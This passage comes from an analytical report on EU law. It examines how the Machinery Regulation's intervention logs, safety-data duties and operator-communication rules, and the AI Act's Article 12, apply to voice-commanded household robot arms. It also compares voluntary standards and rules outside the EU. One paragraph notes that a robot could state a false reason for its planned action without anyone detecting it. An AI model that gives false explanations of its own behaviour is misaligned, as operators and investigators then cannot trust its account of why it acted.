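Both records are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. An owner whose plastic cup melted on the stove cannot use section 1.2.1 to demand the data, and neither can an auditor the owner hired. The word "exclusively" might also stop the manufacturer from using the data for other purposes, such as improving the robot. A manufacturer that wants records for its own accident investigations would be safer keeping a separate set, with its own justification under privacy law.

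Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. The machine must also be able to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely. An auditor could use this information to find out which version of a safety filter was running. But a language model in a data centre is not installed on the machine, so its provider could probably replace it without the machine recording the change.

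Manufacturers have had little time to learn what these logs should look like. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, the technical standard for protecting machines against corrupted software. Many position papers had asked for a delay to sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but in April 2026 the Commission did not foresee one. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved draft guidance on the five-year log in November 2026. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the guidance will not be legally binding.

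### Whether the logs cover a spoken order

The regulation does not mention transcripts or plans, so what follows is interpretation.

An ordinary order such as "Put the cup on the tray" is probably not an "intervention", because Section 1.1.9, headed "Protection against corruption", uses that word for interference with hardware or software. An owner's spoken order to raise the arm's speed limit, however, would change the machine's configuration and probably belongs in the log.

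Whether the one-year duty applies depends on what "self-evolving" means. One reading covers only machines that keep learning after the sale. The regulation's rules on risk assessment support this reading, because they refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Under it, many VLAs would be exempt because they stay the same between updates. A wider reading covers any machine whose behaviour comes from training. Until there is agreed guidance, a cautious manufacturer would assume the wider reading applies.

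Even then, the duty covers only safety systems. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. A filter that keeps the gripper 10 centimetres from a hot stove performs a safety function under this definition, but a speech recogniser usually does not. The table applies this reading to a robot that counts as self-evolving.

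| Part of the trace | Five-year log | One-year data |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript of an ordinary order | No | Probably not |
| Recognition of a spoken "stop" | No | Yes, if the manufacturer relies on it for protection |
| Formula or plan | No | Only if a safety check uses it |
| Movement requested by the VLA | No | Probably, as an input to the filter |
| Measured distance and filtered movement | No | Yes |
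| New version of the filter | Yes | No |
| Change to the speed limit | Probably | No |

If the recogniser drops "not" and the arm gently puts the cup on a cold stove, a manufacturer could therefore meet both duties without a record of the missing word. Section 1.2.1 also forbids a self-evolving machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". The "defined task" is probably the one the manufacturer defined, such as moving kitchen objects, rather than the speaker's order.

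The difference in storage is large. If the filter logs 20 four-byte numbers 15 times a second during 20 minutes of work a day, a year of logs takes about 0.5 GB. A year of the VLA's exact images, at the 5.4 GB a day calculated earlier, would take about 2,000 GB. The narrow reading also protects privacy, because a manufacturer could not cite section 1.2.1 to justify keeping a year of conversations from a user's kitchen.

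### Telling the operator what the robot will do

Section 1.1.6 is more relevant to spoken commands. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt a self-evolving machine to respond to people appropriately, for example in words, and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". An operator is anyone who operates, installs, cleans or repairs the machine, which includes the person giving the command.

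The passage is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing discomfort, fatigue and stress. It doesn't require the robot to save its explanation, and it sets no test of whether the stated reason is the real one. A false reason arguably doesn't communicate anything, but an authority would need the kind of faithfulness test described earlier to detect one. A VLA may also have no complete plan to communicate.

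Section 1.2.2, on control devices, says that if one device can start several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform, with confirmation "where necessary". A microphone that accepts free speech can start many different actions, so it could count as such a device. On this reading, a robot should display "cup to tray, never on stove" and wait for a yes where a mistake could hurt someone, which would give read-back a legal basis.

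But the section was evidently written with buttons and levers in mind. It requires control devices to be clearly visible and to move in a way that is consistent with their effect, which makes no sense for a microphone. A manufacturer could argue that the microphone is only a sensor and that the rule does not apply. The purpose of the rule favours applying it, since an operator who cannot see which action will follow faces the same danger with a microphone as with a button. Another part of the section supports this reading by requiring that, where a hazard is involved, only a deliberate action can produce the effect. A robot that acts on speech from a television would be unlikely to comply. None of these passages requires a record of the display or the answer.

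### How machinery moved out of the AI Act's direct duties

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems. If a product is covered by a law listed in Annex I of the Act and must be assessed by an outside body, an AI system is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A of the annex, but only a few of its articles apply to those under Section B, where the remaining requirements have to come from the product's own law.

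The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Parliament had wanted to move all the listed product laws, but the final text moved only machinery. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's, including those on logs. It will do this by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block within two months. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

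The 2026 regulation also affects whether a speech recogniser counts as a safety component. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording, under which AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, automation or convenience. The exemption should not apply if the recogniser could miss the word "not" and cause the robot to move a plastic cup to a lit burner, even if the manufacturer describes voice control as a convenience.

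Oddly, making the robot safer could remove the duty to log the recogniser, the part that misunderstood the order. If a separate filter reliably keeps the arm away from lit burners, a recognition error may no longer endanger anyone, and the recogniser may then no longer be high-risk.

### What Article 12 adds

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

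| Record | What it covers | Minimum period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery: intervention and version log | Interventions and new safety software in any machine | Five years after upload | Showing an authority that the machine complies |
| Machinery: safety decision data | Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year | The same |
| AI Act logs | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring of high-risk AI | Six months | Finding risks and monitoring the system |

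The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a shorter period but for wider purposes, including monitoring. An auditor would find a log made for monitoring more useful than one kept only for an authority. It is not yet clear how the Commission will combine the two sets of rules for machines.

Article 12 doesn't list transcripts or audio either. It prescribes particular entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, developers of other systems must decide what to record based on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. A sensible risk assessment for a voice-commanded arm would include misheard orders, which would be a good reason to log the transcript.

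*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or uncorrected misunderstandings. For example, if the speaker says "No, the other one" while the robot's arm is moving, an ordinary log may record both the sentence and the movement but not whether the robot treated the sentence as a correction or a new order.

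A robot that is a medical device remains in Section A. Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm could qualify if its manufacturer sold it as a way to compensate for a disability. If it needed outside assessment and its AI counted as high-risk, Article 12 would apply to it from 2 August 2028, without any delegated act for machinery. However, the Commission can limit such duties where the law covering a product already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

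### Double assessment and delay

Industry argued that without the move, manufacturers would have to show compliance twice, once for the AI component and once for the whole machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, claims that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in its first year. That figure is a maximum, and the association has an interest in the change. The AI Act already allowed companies to combine some of the work, such as risk management, so the real saving depends on how much they would have duplicated. Manufacturers will still have to build the logs once the delegated act applies.

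Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* presents the European Trade Union Confederation's opposing case. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The confederation objects that workers may have to wait until August 2028 for AI-specific protection, and argues that standards cannot fill gaps in the law.

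The complaint about delay is only partly convincing. The same 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any sooner under Section A. The Machinery Regulation's one-year duty starts earlier, in January 2027, and could cover the forklift's brake if the forklift counts as self-evolving. However, section 1.2.1 would not give the driver a right to see the data.

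The confederation's concern about what the new rules will contain is harder to dismiss. Under Section A, the duties would have applied automatically on the date in the law, but now they depend on the Commission writing an equivalent text in time and on Parliament and the Council not blocking it. EUROGIP also notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

### Voluntary standards and other countries

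IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to what an auditor needs. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, led the group that wrote it. The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. Section 1.1.6 of the Machinery Regulation does not require honest information about causes.

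IEEE 7001 defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires a manual with example scenarios. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. For investigators, higher levels require the system to record more, including the reasons for its decisions. Developers can choose different levels for different groups, so a claim that a robot follows IEEE 7001 means little without the level for each group.

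ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It deals mainly with physical hazards and the reliability of safety functions, and does not cover household or medical robots. In 2025 ISO was also drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. Neither standard replaces a trace of spoken commands.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has relied on general machine rules instead of a robot-specific standard. Employers generally have to record serious work-related injuries and keep those records for five years, but they describe the injury, not the command the robot received or the motion it planned.

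China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A manufacturer that processes speech on its own servers in China would probably count as an operator. Its logs could show when a server received the kitchen order, but they would not have to include the transcript.
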